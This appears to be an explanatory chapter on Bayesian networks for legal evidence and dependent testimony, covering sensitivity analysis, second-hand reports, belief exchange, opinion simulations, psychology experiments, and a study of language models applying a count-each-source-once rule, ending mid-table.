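Critics object first that most of the numbers are guesses. In 2026, van Leeuwen and Hampson's *Casing the Joint* tested this objection on a network of a real Dutch case, a supermarket robbery. The network has 51 nodes, 15 of them for reliability, and the two modellers chose its probabilities together. They started with a probability of guilt of 0.0001, roughly estimated from the number of gun-owning men in the area. Evidence that the defendant walked like the robber raised it to 0.32, and the rest of the prosecution's evidence raised it to 0.94. The defence's evidence lowered it to 0.78. A witness in the shop had at first recognised only the robber's accent. After learning who the defendant was, she said that he was her ex-partner, which raised the probability to 0.998.

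They then checked the network by examining each item's likelihood ratio, adding the items one at a time, and calculating the probability of guilt for every possible combination of 16 items. The checks exposed several faults. The ex-partner's late recognition had the highest ratio, 141, though both modellers thought it should count for less. With a ratio of 10, the final probability of guilt would have been about 0.97. Another witness had seen a tattoo on the robber's neck, and the defendant has no such tattoo, but this evidence had a ratio of 0.96 and so almost no effect. The evidence about the gun had no effect.

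The second check also showed that separate likelihood ratios can mislead when items of evidence are dependent. Three items linked the defendant's car to the robbery. The first raised the probability of guilt from 0.73 to 0.87, and the other two, with ratios of 12 and 14, raised it only to 0.89. Multiplying the ratios as if the three items were independent given H would have given 0.999.

The case partly supports the critics, because every number in the network had looked reasonable by itself. The checks compare the network with its makers' intuitions, not with the facts, and van Leeuwen and Hampson admit that when the two disagree, the intuitions may be wrong. A network with a badly chosen number can produce a very confident answer. Schum also found that in the likelihood formulas, some large changes to an input hardly affect the result, while some tiny ones change it drastically.

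The usual reply to doubtful numbers is sensitivity analysis, which means changing them and seeing how the result changes. In the park case, the chance that a lying killer would invent a Samoan is a guess. The defendant who knew nothing of the DNA is guilty with probability of about 0.11 if that chance is 0.01, 0.36 if it is 0.05, and 0.71 if it is 0.2, so no court should rely on the figure of 0.36. But the defendant who had heard about the DNA is guilty with probability of about 0.91, and the first defendant's probability stays below that unless a lying killer would invent a Samoan more than 86% of the time. The conclusion that a court should find out when the defendant heard about the DNA is therefore much safer than any of the probabilities.

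Different analysts also draw different graphs, as Wigmore expected of his charts. There is still no standard method for modelling a whole case. Van Leeuwen and Hampson's network merges two that they had built separately. Reusable fragments reduce the problem. In Dawid and Mortera's testimony fragment, the same small filter, which passes a value on with some chance of error, models both objectivity and veracity, and the analyst can reuse the whole fragment for each witness. Fragments are also small enough to check, unlike the full network. But they don't settle which circumstances belong in the graph, and each yes/no circumstance that bears directly on a report doubles the size of that report's probability table. Di Bello notes that a yes/no node with ten such parents needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations.

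Courts have been wary of putting numbers on evidence. In 1971 the American legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued that probabilities not based on observed frequencies would mislead jurors by their precision. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales took a similar view in R v T (2010), a case about a shoe mark. Defenders of using probabilities reply that jurors weigh evidence anyway, and that vague words hide mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* treats probability theory as a way to spot errors such as the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability of innocence given the evidence. For example, a shoe mark that fits one person in a thousand would fit about fifty people in a town of 50,000, so a match does not mean the defendant has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being innocent. *Formal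 and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* found that inconsistencies in people's assessments of evidence disappeared when they judged its fine-grained details.

A network can be useful even if the jury never sees it. Wigmore wanted lawyers to draw their charts before the trial, to find the gaps in their own arguments while they could still fix them. They don't need exact probabilities to see that Wade's statement depends on the same fact as Pelser's, or that someone should ask when the defendant heard about the DNA.

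## News that reaches us second-hand

A listener who hears from both Alex and Jessie can combine their reports. Suppose instead that Alex and Jessie tell a third friend, Danny, and the listener hears only Danny, who says that a storm is coming. It should still matter whether Alex and Jessie heard the same forecast. If they did, the graph is

```
      ↗ ALEX   ↘
H → E            DANNY
      ↘ JESSIE ↗
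```

If they heard different forecasts, E becomes E1 and E2, as before. How much less should the listener believe Danny in the first case than in the second?

In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch and colleagues argue that a listener cannot answer this question with a Bayesian network, even if they know everyone involved and who has spoken to whom.

1. The node for Danny needs a table with the chance that he says "storm" for each combination of his friends' reports. The table describes how Danny behaves, not how he ought to weigh what he heard.
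2. When the listener heard Alex and Jessie directly, the network calculated the effect of their dependence. Now Danny combines their reports, and the result of his doing so is something the listener has to put into the network. A listener who wants the table to include the right discount must already know the discount.
3. The listener can't get the table by working out what Danny should believe. A network's probabilities belong to an outside observer, so the probability at Danny's node is the listener's uncertainty about what Danny will say. It is not Danny's belief about the storm. To use the network for both, Danny would have to be an observer and a node at once.

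Pilditch and colleagues illustrate this with Danny, who says "storm" with probability 0.7 if both friends did, 0.5 if they disagreed and 0.3 if neither did. With the earlier numbers (a prior of 0.5, and 80% accuracy for forecasts and friends), his "storm" raises the listener's belief in a storm to 0.572, whether or not the friends heard the same forecast. They say this follows trivially from using the same probabilities for Danny in both cases.

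### What the same table can do

A different table for Danny shows that this explanation is wrong. Suppose he is cautious and says "storm" exactly when both friends do. Hearing "storm" from him is then the same as hearing it from both of them, so even though Danny's table is the same in both cases, the listener's belief is 0.76 if the friends heard one forecast and 0.82 if they heard two.

The 0.572 comes from a special feature of the table that Pilditch and colleagues chose. Each friend who says "storm" adds 0.2 to the chance that Danny does, whatever the other friend says. Each friend says "storm" with probability 0.68 if one is coming, so Danny says it with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.572. A shared forecast changes only the probability that the friends agree, which isn't part of this sum, so the result stays the same.

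For any other table, write t₂ for the chance that Danny says "storm" if both friends do, t₀ if neither does, and t₁ if only one does (supposing, for simplicity, that he treats the friends alike). His chance of saying "storm" is then

t₀ + (t₁ − t₀) × 2 × P(a given friend says "storm") + d × P(both say "storm")

where d = t₂ − 2t₁ + t₀. Sharing a forecast raises the probability that both say "storm" from 0.46 to 0.52 if a storm is coming, and from 0.10 to 0.16 if not. If d is zero, this makes no difference.

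| When Danny says "storm" | d | Belief, shared forecast | Belief, separate forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With probability 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Only if both friends do | 1 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| If at least one friend does | −1 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In the last row, Danny's report is slightly stronger evidence when his friends heard the same forecast. This is because this credulous Danny sometimes says "storm" when his friends disagree, and they disagree less often after a shared forecast.

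The table with d = 0 is a natural choice because, with two friends, d is always 0 if Danny treats "storm" and "no storm" even-handedly. If he says "storm" after two "storm" reports as often as he says "no storm" after two denials, then t₂ + t₀ = 1. If he is also neutral when they disagree, then t₁ = 0.5 and d = 1 − 1 = 0. With three friends, even-handedness no longer has this effect. For example, if Danny reports what most of them said, his report raises belief to 0.74 if they heard one forecast and 0.76 if they heard three.

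The network also limits how strongly anyone should believe Danny, whatever his table contains. His friends either both said "storm", disagreed, or both said there would be none. A listener who knew which would have a belief in a storm of 0.76, 0.50 or 0.24 if the friends heard the same forecast, and 0.82, 0.50 or 0.18 if they heard different ones. After hearing only Danny, the listener's belief is a weighted average of the three, so it can't exceed 0.76 with one forecast or 0.82 with two. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves the general principle that summarizing, repeating or reworking evidence can't produce more information about the world than the evidence contained. The limit on Danny assumes that he had no other evidence, such as a look at the sky.

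### Where Danny's table comes from

The argument is still correct that the right discount depends on the table, which somebody has to supply. Suppose a listener thinks Danny is equally likely to be the cautious or the credulous kind. The average d is then zero, and Danny's "storm" raises belief to 0.68 whether or not the friends shared a forecast, just as Alex's report alone would have. A listener who knows nothing about how Danny weighs his friends' reports may therefore have no reason to discount his report for a shared forecast, even after learning about it.

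The same problem arose with Bailey, who read Campbell's report before finishing her own. Her table also had to come from an estimate of how she reacts to a colleague. Unlike Bailey, Danny has no evidence of his own, so he contributes only his judgement about what others told him.

One way to get a table is to observe Danny. If we have recorded his predictions and the weather, we need only the rates at which he says "storm" before stormy days and before calm ones, and we can leave Alex and Jessie out of the graph. But the rates go out of date if his friends change their habits. The cautious Danny says "storm" before 46% of stormy days and 10% of calm ones when his friends use separate forecasts, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If they start listening to the same forecast, he says it before 52% of stormy days and 16% of calm ones. He then predicts more of the storms, but the ratio falls to 3.25.

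The other way is to model how Danny reasons. The model must include his degree of belief and a rule for when he speaks, since two people with the same belief may differ in how readily they announce it. Suppose Danny uses Bayes' rule and says "storm" only if his belief is at least 0.8. Both friends have told him that a storm is coming.

| Forecasts the friends heard | What Danny assumes | Danny's belief | What Danny says | Listener's belief |
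|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | 0.82 | "Storm" | 0.82 |
| Shared | Separate | 0.82 | "Storm" | 0.76 |
| Separate | Shared | 0.76 | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Shared | Shared | 0.76 | Nothing | 0.50 |

The listener here knows which forecasts the friends heard and what Danny assumes about them, but not what they told him. Danny's silence is not evidence of either a storm or calm weather, because he is equally likely to stay silent about both. If he were willing to speak at a belief of 0.7, he would say "storm" in all four rows, and only the first column would matter.

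In this model, Danny can be both observer and node because he has each role in a different network. He is the observer in the network that contains the storm, the forecasts and his two friends, and his belief is calculated from it. He is a node in the listener's network, where that belief and his rule for speaking determine the node's table. Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, do this for groups of people who update on one another's statements. They assume that everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is. Everybody's beliefs then follow from the evidence each person started with, so an observer can treat them like any other variable. Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024), in *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, compare people with an idealized reasoner who interprets each message in light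 of the path it travelled.

Pilditch and colleagues anticipate this move and object that it replaces the actual Danny with a hypothetical one who reasons as we think he should. The objection is fair, and it identifies the method's main weakness. If the real Danny never asks where his friends got their information, a listener who assumes that he does will believe him too much when the friends relied on the same forecast. But a network can represent a careless Danny as easily as a careful one, as in the second row of the table. The difficulty for the listener is finding out which he is.

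Nobody appears to have published a reply to the 2025 argument yet. Pilditch and colleagues also list three already known obstacles, which they regard as less fundamental than their own. The calculations above suggest that the older obstacles are more fundamental, because they are harder to get round.

### When nobody knows who spoke to whom

Real listeners seldom know where Danny's friends got their news, or even who his friends are. A listener who is unsure only about which of two graphs is right can add a node for the choice between them. If the listener gives a shared forecast a prior probability of 0.50 and the cautious Danny says "storm", belief in the storm is 0.79. The probability that the forecast was shared rises to 0.55, because friends who share a forecast agree more often.

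This doesn't scale well, because ten people have 90 possible one-way links between them and so more than 10²⁷ possible networks. The reports themselves don't help much in choosing among these networks. Bara proves this with two equally accurate reports that both say "yes" on a question with a prior of 0.5. If each is right with probability 0.7, belief should be 0.70 if the second is a copy of the first and 0.84 if they are independent given the truth. Someone who sees only the reports has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 0.07 in one of them. Similar wording suggests copying, but people can reword a copy, and two people who saw the same event may describe it in the same words.

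One remedy is to pass on where the information came from. In an example from Pilditch and colleagues, three people each tell you that "someone saw a bear" in the neighbourhood, and you can't tell whether there were three sightings or one. If all three say that John saw a bear on Tuesday at 10 pm, you know to count one sighting. Danny could likewise repeat what each friend said and which forecast that friend had heard, and let the listener combine the reports. The listener would then need to know only whether Danny repeats the evidence accurately, not how he weighs it.

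Bara proposes a systematic version for groups of AI agents, in which each report carries a record of the evidence it came from. A report that someone derived entirely from reports already counted would then leave belief unchanged. But such records have limits:

- Two reports with different recorded sources may still share an unrecorded one.
- People who want to seem independent can falsify their records.
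- A record that two reports share a source doesn't show how strongly this makes them dependent. For Alex and Jessie, that depends on how often each of them misreports a forecast.

Pilditch and colleagues also suggest limiting how densely social media connect people, and using prediction markets, where people bet on the answer. Someone who knows that the crowd is repeating one weak source can profit by betting heavily against the crowd's answer. This reduces the harm done by dependent reports without anyone having to calculate how much to discount them.

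### Conversations that run both ways

Alex and Jessie may talk to each other before either talks to Danny. An arrow from ALEX to JESSIE and another back would make a cycle, which a Bayesian network doesn't allow. Pilditch and colleagues count this as an obstacle but acknowledge that there may be technical solutions. The standard one is to use a separate variable for each thing a person says:

```
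ALEX1   → JESSIE2 → ALEX3
JESSIE1 → ALEX2   → JESSIE3
```

Each person's earlier statements also have arrows to their later ones, which the diagram leaves out. Time runs from left to right, so no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. But the tables become large. By the tenth round, Alex has made nine statements and heard nine from Jessie. If each is "yes" or "no", the table for Alex's next statement needs 262,144 rows to cover these eighteen statements alone.

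When a network has cycles, people's own opinions can come back to them and be mistaken for new evidence. Suppose Alex and Jessie have each read a different forecast of a storm, each right 80% of the time, and they tell each other how probable they think a storm is. Both start at 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. After one exchange, both correctly reach 16 to 1, or 0.94. If they then exchange views again, each hears "0.94" from the other. That figure reflects only the two forecasts they have already taken into account, so their odds should stay at 16 to 1 however many times they talk. But if each treats it as independent evidence, both reach 256 to 1, and the next exchange takes them to 65,536 to 1.

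Rahimian, Jadbabaie and Mossel, in *Complexity of Bayesian Belief Exchange over a Network*, distinguish this mistake, known as "data incest", from "redundancy neglect", which is failing to notice that several of the people you listen to had the same source. If Alex and Jessie had read the same forecast, 0.80 would already have been the right answer, and redundancy neglect would have led them astray in the first exchange.

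### Recovering the original evidence

A rational listener can avoid both mistakes by working backwards from what people say to the evidence they started with. Rahimian and colleagues describe a method in which the listener lists every combination of evidence people might have had, works out what everyone would have said in each case, and rules out the combinations that don't fit what they did say.

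Suppose Alex, Jessie and a fourth friend, Kim, have each read a different forecast, and each states the resulting probability of a storm. Kim talks to Alex and Jessie, who both talk to Danny. At first Alex and Jessie each tell Danny "0.80". After hearing from Kim, they each say "0.50". What should Danny believe?

1. There are eight possible combinations of three forecasts.
2. The first statements show that Alex and Jessie both read forecasts of a storm. This leaves two combinations, one for each forecast that Kim might have read.
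3. If Kim had read a forecast of a storm, Alex and Jessie would have gone up to 0.94. They went down to 0.50, so Kim's forecast was for no storm.
4. Two forecasts point to a storm and one points against it, so the odds are 4 × 4 / 4 = 4 to 1, and Danny should believe in the storm to degree 0.80.

If Danny had taken the latest statements at face value, he would have stopped at 0.50, because he would have counted Kim's forecast twice.

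The list doubles with each additional person, and a shortcut that works for every network is unlikely to exist. Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, proved that the problem is NP-hard, as exact inference in general is. Their proof uses a puzzle about diagrams of dots and lines, in which the goal is to find the fewest dots that together touch every line. They turn any such diagram into a network in which one person should be almost certain of one answer if a few dots suffice, and almost certain of the opposite answer if nearly all the dots are needed. So even a rough answer is hard to find, already by the third round of statements. Their 2018 paper shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard if people repeatedly announce which answer they think more likely. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory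 but possibly an enormous amount of time. It contains all of NP, and most computer scientists think it is larger.

These results describe the worst case, and Hązła and colleagues don't claim that such networks are common. The calculation is easy when people hear directly from everyone whose views reach them through others. If Kim had also spoken to Danny, Danny would not have needed to infer Kim's forecast. It is also easy when nobody outside a person's direct contacts can reach that person by two routes. The person can then add up what is new in each contact's latest statement and subtract anything already counted. Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2010) found another easy case, in which everyone starts with one measurement of a quantity, with normally distributed errors, and repeatedly announces an estimate. Everyone ends up with the belief they would have had from seeing all the measurements.

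Danny's case, with two or three friends, takes a few lines to work out. The hardness results matter for a large social network, where the listener would also have to know the whole network and assume that everyone in it reasons perfectly.

### Simulations that treat every source as independent

Researchers who simulate how opinions spread through a group avoid these obstacles with a simplifying assumption. One well-known simulation is Laputa, a program by Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson. *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson 2011) introduced it to study which social practices lead people to the truth. The agents in Laputa all consider one yes/no question. Each has a degree of belief in the answer "yes", a private source, and a degree of trust in that source and in each person they listen to. They speak when their belief passes a threshold, and they update their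 beliefs and their trust by Bayes' rule.

In one run, Sherlock Holmes starts with a belief of 0.52 in "yes" and hears his brother Mycroft say "no". Holmes expects Mycroft to be right only 19% of the time, so he takes the "no" as evidence for "yes". The likelihood ratio is 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3, and his belief in "yes" rises to 0.82.

When an agent hears several people at once, it multiplies their likelihood ratios as if their reports were independent given the truth. The agent therefore needs to know only whom it listens to, not the rest of the network, and it can update with one multiplication per message, without reconstructing anyone's original evidence. People can talk in both directions because the program runs in rounds. Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, defend this independence assumption as a description of what people do by default when they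 have no reason to suspect that their sources have conferred. They admit that it is less plausible as a standard of good reasoning, because agents become less independent the longer they talk.

Treating repeated reports as independent evidence leads to double counting. If an agent trusts a speaker to be right 75% of the time, each "yes" triples the odds, so ten repetitions multiply them by 59,049, although only the first was evidence. (Laputa also updates trust, so the exact figures differ.) *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson 2020) recounts a simulation in which agents who mostly trusted one another and leaned slightly towards "yes" talked for ten rounds without consulting any outside source. By the end, almost all of them were certain of "yes", although talking could at best have pooled any evidence behind their initial opinions.

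Repetition can also push people's beliefs further apart. Olsson describes a source that keeps saying "yes" to Mary, who starts with a 0.75 belief that the answer is "yes", and to John, who starts at 0.25. Both think the source is probably no better than chance, but allow that it may be somewhat reliable or somewhat biased. The first "yes" changes neither belief. But Mary expected it and John did not, so her trust in the source rises from 0.50 to 0.51 and his falls to 0.49. The next "yes" therefore moves Mary towards "yes" and John towards "no", and each repetition widens the gap. After twenty rounds, Mary is nearly certain that the answer is "yes" and John is nearly certain that it is "no".

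Groups in Laputa often split into opposing camps, and in 2018 Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel tested whether double counting explains this. They stopped agents from sending a message unless they had consulted their private source since their last one. The groups still split completely within 30 rounds, and Olsson accepts that double counting is not the root cause. He attributes the splits to agents that allow that a source may be systematically wrong, and so take reports from sources they distrust as evidence for the opposite. But the test only stopped agents from repeating themselves without consulting their source again. An agent that has consulted its source still announces a belief that includes everything it heard from others, so data incest and redundancy neglect can both continue.

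Olsson concludes that even ideally rational people may polarize, but the simulated agents treat dependent sources as independent, and in that respect they are not ideally rational. The simulations are therefore better evidence about people who use Bayes' rule but never ask where their friends' opinions came from.

Vallinder and Olsson mention that the assumption can be rescued by reading each message as a claim that there is a *new, independent* reason for the answer. Multiplying the ratios is then correct whenever the claim is true. But agents in Laputa send messages whenever their belief is high enough, whether or not they have found a new reason, so on this reading many of their messages would be false. Rules about when to send messages would help more. Angere and Olsson found that adding links to a network in Laputa made the group perform worse, which they think is partly due to "spamming"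 with low-quality information. Denser networks could do better if there were restrictions on what agents communicate.

Bara's simulations, which involve no conversation, measure the effect of assuming that reports are independent. Each piece of evidence is a noisy measurement of some quantity, and each report adds more noise. A formula that treats the reports as independent produces a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. It does so with one report, but with 32 reports of the same piece of evidence, the range contains the true value only 38% of the time. A formula that allows for the shared evidence stays at 95%.

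## How people and language models handle dependent reports

Bara's formula went wrong because it treated every report as independent. To find out whether people make the same mistake, psychologists tell them a story about several sources, ask what they believe after each report, and compare their answers with the probabilities from a Bayesian network. The comparison is fair only if the network's tables describe the situation as the participant sees it. A participant who thinks Bailey will copy Campbell's report should react to Bailey's report differently from one who thinks Bailey will use Campbell's report to check her own work.

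In the sabotage study, Pilditch and colleagues built a separate network for each of their 200 participants. Each network used that person's own estimates of how often Bailey would err after a correct report from Campbell and after an incorrect one, and took its other probabilities from the story. A participant whose later answers disagree with the network therefore contradicts their own estimates, not just the researchers'.

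Participants judged whether sabotage had more support when Bailey had read Campbell's report or when she had worked alone, or whether the support was the same in both scenarios. They answered before any report, after Bailey reported sabotage, and after Campbell agreed or disagreed with her. The two middle columns below use the median estimates, 15% and 36%.

| Stage | Bailey worked alone | Bailey read Campbell's report | Participants who agreed with their own network |
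|---|---|---|---|
| No report yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 59% |
| Bailey says "sabotage" | 0.80 | 0.81 | 34% |
| Campbell agrees | 0.94 | 0.90 | 46% |
| Campbell disagrees | 0.50 | 0.52 | 36% |

Participants matched the network no more often than chance, which is one in three, when they had only Bailey's report or when Campbell contradicted her. At those stages the median person's network slightly favours the scenario in which Bailey had read the report, but participants tended to avoid it.

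This is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it seems. For the median person, the two scenarios differ by only 0.01 after Bailey's report, so answering "the same" is nearly right but counts as a mistake. About four in ten participants also picked one scenario before any report had arrived, when neither could support sabotage more than the other. They may have been answering a different question, such as which investigation they would rather rely on. Participants' probability estimates moved in the right direction but too little. When the reports agreed, participants gave the independent scenario a higher probability, by roughly the margin their networks implied.

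### One sample, two technicians

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2019), in *Shared Evidence*, asked 196 people to play a doctor who could not examine a patient's cell samples and had to rely on laboratory technicians. A sample contained a biomarker with probability 0.9 if the patient had the disease and 0.1 if not. Each technician reported correctly on a sample 80% of the time, and the prior probability of disease was 0.5. The first technician always examined sample 1. The second examined sample 1 again for some participants and sample 2 for the others.

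1. One report that the biomarker is present has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the patient is ill and 0.26 if not. Belief should be 0.74.
2. If a second technician finds the biomarker in the same sample, the two reports have probability 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.58 if the patient is ill and 0.10 if not. Belief should be 0.85.
3. If the second technician finds it in a different sample, the probabilities are 0.74² = 0.55 and 0.26² = 0.07. Belief should be 0.89.

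Participants gave much the same estimates whichever sample the second technician had examined. But the correct answers for the two cases differ by only 0.04, and participants generally updated too little, so the experiment could easily have missed a small adjustment.

The next report, in which a third technician examined sample 2 and contradicted the first two, was a better test. If the first two technicians had both examined sample 1, belief should fall to 0.67. If the second and third had both examined sample 2, their reports cancel exactly, and belief should return to 0.74, its value after the first report. Participants' estimates again did not depend on which technicians had examined the same sample.

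After the first report, participants also chose which sample the second technician should examine. About half (51%) wanted a different sample, 36% wanted the same one, and 13% saw no difference. In the networks, a different sample was always the better choice. Some of those who chose the same sample may have wanted to check the first technician's work. Examining sample 1 again is the better way to find out what it contains, but the doctor needed to know whether the patient was ill.

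### Experts from the same school

People seem to do better with shared reliability. In a 2018 study, Madsen and colleagues asked 100 people how likely it was that the UK stock market would crash within six months, and that Norway's salmon population would grow by more than 10% within five years. The average answers were 0.29 for the crash and 0.77 for the growth. Participants then heard from three economists or three biologists, one after another, each completely certain that the event would happen.

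Participants' trust in the first economist fell from 0.64 after that economist predicted a crash, then recovered to 0.62 as the other two agreed, much as the model of reliability revision predicts for an unlikely claim. At the end, participants trusted all three economists about equally, so they must have gone back and revised their opinion of the first.

Participants then learned that all three experts had studied at the same school and followed the same theories. They judged two possible continuations, one in which the school was known for sloppy and outdated teaching and one in which it was known for excellent teaching.

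| | After three reports | Same bad school | Same good school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a crash | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Trust in the economists | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Belief in salmon growth | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Trust in the biologists | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

When people learned that the school was bad, their belief in a crash fell almost to where it had started, which is reasonable. Their belief also fell when they learned that the school was good, which is harder to justify. Madsen and colleagues count this second fall in favour of the model, but their own graph seems to predict a rise. Once a listener knows that the school is good, the economists' reports are again independent given the truth, and the listener has reason to trust each economist more than before. Belief may have fallen because the economists also followed the same theories, which even a good school may have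 got wrong.

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, repeated the study with 100 new participants and got similar results. In a second experiment, with another 100 people, participants were not told whether the school was good or bad. Half were told that the experts had attended the same school, and half that they had attended different schools. Belief and trust fell in the first group and hardly changed in the second. The two groups clearly differed in belief in the salmon scenario, but a direct comparison showed no clear difference in the crash scenario.

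Belief in the claim should fall when people learn that these experts went to the same school, because participants' average trust in the experts started above 0.5. At that level of trust, in the simplest case, where the school alone determines whether its graduates are reliable, three agreeing reports always support the claim less than they would from people with separate reliabilities. When sources are probably unreliable, learning that they have a shared background can raise belief, as it did for the witnesses who chose among ten suspects. The experiments did not include such sources, so they cannot show whether people follow the network or simply discount experts who have something in common.

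### Noticing dependence without using it

In *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024) asked people directly how dependent two reports were. Each of 80 participants read one story about a possible tumour and one about a suspect's guilt, where the prior probability of the tumour or of guilt was 10%. In each story, two investigators reported that the tumour was there or that the suspect was guilty. One was a novice, wrong one time in five, and the other a senior, wrong one time in twenty. In one of the two stories, the second investigator had read the first one's report.

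When the second investigator had read the first's report, participants rated the dependence between the reports at 46 out of 100 on average, compared with 11 when the investigator had not. They also saw more dependence when a novice had read a senior's report than the other way round. But their final beliefs did not differ significantly, at 84% with dependence and 87% without it. For independent reports the correct answer is 89%, since the two reports multiply the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 4 and 19. If the second investigator had simply copied the first, belief should have stayed at 68% after a senior's report and 31% after a novice's. Participants who saw more dependence did raise their beliefs less after the second report, but the correlation was weak (−0.2).

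Strittmatter and colleagues also tried to build a network for each participant, but this failed. They asked how likely the second doctor was to find a tumour if the first doctor had been right, and if the first had been wrong. Participants' answers implied that the first report influenced the second even in the story where the second doctor had never seen it, so their networks were the same for both stories. The researchers suspect that the question itself suggested a connection.

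The same gap between noticing dependence and using it appears in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2025), a larger study that combined all three kinds of dependence. The researchers told people about a warehouse fire that an investigator named Eric blamed on arson, partly because of an oily rag. Of the two other investigators available, Robert had read Eric's report and Jimmy hadn't. The researchers varied whether these two worked for Eric's company, whether they examined the same evidence as Eric, and whether they agreed with him. They analysed the answers of 465 people.

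Most participants said they would rather see Jimmy's report than Robert's. This preference was strongest when Robert and Jimmy shared Eric's company and evidence. When they shared neither, more people thought the two reports would be equally valuable. But after reading the reports, participants changed their belief in arson according to whether the new report agreed with Eric's. Who wrote it, and whether the company or evidence was shared, made no clear difference. The design may have hidden an effect, because everyone read Robert's report first and then had to imagine that they had read only Jimmy's.

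Participants lost more trust in Jimmy for contradicting Eric than they did in Robert. Madsen and colleagues had expected people to trust the independent investigator more. However, the result fits the sabotage example, where Bailey's disagreement counted for more if she had read Campbell's report.

Participants in *Belief revision in a micro-social network* (Fränken, Theodoropoulos and colleagues, 2020) combined their own experience of a political question with reports from a few peers. They gave different weight to dependent and independent peers, and treated peers' reports as much weaker evidence than what they had seen for themselves.

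### Why the results differ

The way researchers pose the question may be part of the explanation. People tend to favour independent sources when they compare two investigations or choose whom to hear from. When they put a number on a single case, as with the cell samples, the tumour and the fire, they mostly go by whether the reports agree. Participants in the school studies also put numbers on a single case, but they learned about the school only after hearing all the reports, so it was the only thing that had changed since their last answer. Researchers could test whether the timing or the kind of dependence matters by telling people that two technicians had used one sample only after they have heard all the reports. The fire study suggests that timing matters, because working for the same company is also a shared background and had no visible effect there.

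The phrase "sloppy teaching" also implies that the experts are less reliable, so participants could lower their trust without considering dependence. Only the experiment that left the school's quality open isolates the connection between the experts, and its results were less clear.

People can also overlook dependence when they have other information to consider. Strittmatter and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Pilditch and others in which people saw the advantage of independence when two equally reliable experts agreed, but overlooked it when one expert was better than the other. In the tumour and guilt stories, one investigator was always better. Their review of earlier work also shows mixed results. Yousif, Aboody and Keil found in 2019 that people rely too much on a consensus of dependent sources even when they know they should discount it. Mercier and Miton found in the same year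 that people respond to simple signs that sources are not independent. Madsen and colleagues think that familiar settings such as workplace gossip may make those signs easier to use.

A harder problem with all comparisons of this kind is that participants read a story, while the researchers draw the graph. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that people who undervalue dependent reports may be bad at the arithmetic or may be picturing a different structure. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that people may trust professionals not to let a colleague's report sway them. Someone who believes this would draw no arrow between the two doctors, and should give the same answer in both stories. Asking participants for the probabilities, as in the sabotage study, only partly solves the problem, because the answers fill in the tables of a graph the researchers have already chosen. Researchers could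 instead ask participants to draw the arrows, or give them a finished graph with its tables so that they only have to do the calculation.

### Language models and the count-once rule

Researchers can put the whole network into a language model's prompt. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) did this in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* to test a common instruction for programs that use language models to combine search results or messages from other models. Several of these texts may go back to one source, so the model is often told to count each source once. That is correct if the texts are copies, and Shao and colleagues worked out what happens when they are not.

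The researchers wrote 2,976 puzzles about yes/no questions. Each puzzle has three reports from each of two sources, and every report is right with probability 0.65. The graph is the same as the one for friends who heard the same forecast. Each source has an answer that may be wrong, and each report may misstate it. The researchers varied δ, the correlation between whether two reports from the same source are right. At δ = 0, the source is always right and errors arise separately in each report, so the reports are independent given the truth. At δ = 1, reports from the same source are exact copies.

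For δ = 0.3, the value of three agreeing reports follows in four steps.

1. One report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35 = 1.86.
2. The source is right with probability 0.749, and each report misstates it with probability 0.199.
3. If the answer is "yes", all three reports say so with probability 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387. If it is "no", they do so with probability 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135. The likelihood ratio is 2.87.
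4. Since 1.86 to the power 1.70 is 2.87, the three reports are worth 1.70 independent ones.

| δ | Source is right | Report misstates the source | Three agreeing reports are worth | Error if each source counts once | Error if all reports count as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 3.00 | 0.0447 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.70 | 0.0235 | 0.0092 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.0117 | 0.0209 |
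| 1 | 0.65 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0296 |

The errors are average squared distances from the exact probability, so an error of 0.0447 is equivalent to being off by about 0.21 every time. Counting each source once is right only when the reports are copies. When dependence is weak, this method gives larger errors than ignoring the dependence.

Some of this damage arises when a source's reports disagree, because Shao and colleagues told the models to use each source's earliest report. If a source reports "yes" twice and "no" once, the three reports together provide exactly as much evidence as one "yes" at any δ below 1, but the earliest may be the "no". Using the majority of each source's reports instead would more than halve the error at δ = 0, to 0.0188.

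They gave the puzzles to two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, with little or no reasoning allowed, first without the instruction and then with it. The last two columns show how much the instruction reduced each model's error, so a negative number means the error increased.

| Model | Followed the rule at δ = 0 (of 744 puzzles) | Benefit at δ = 0 | Benefit at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
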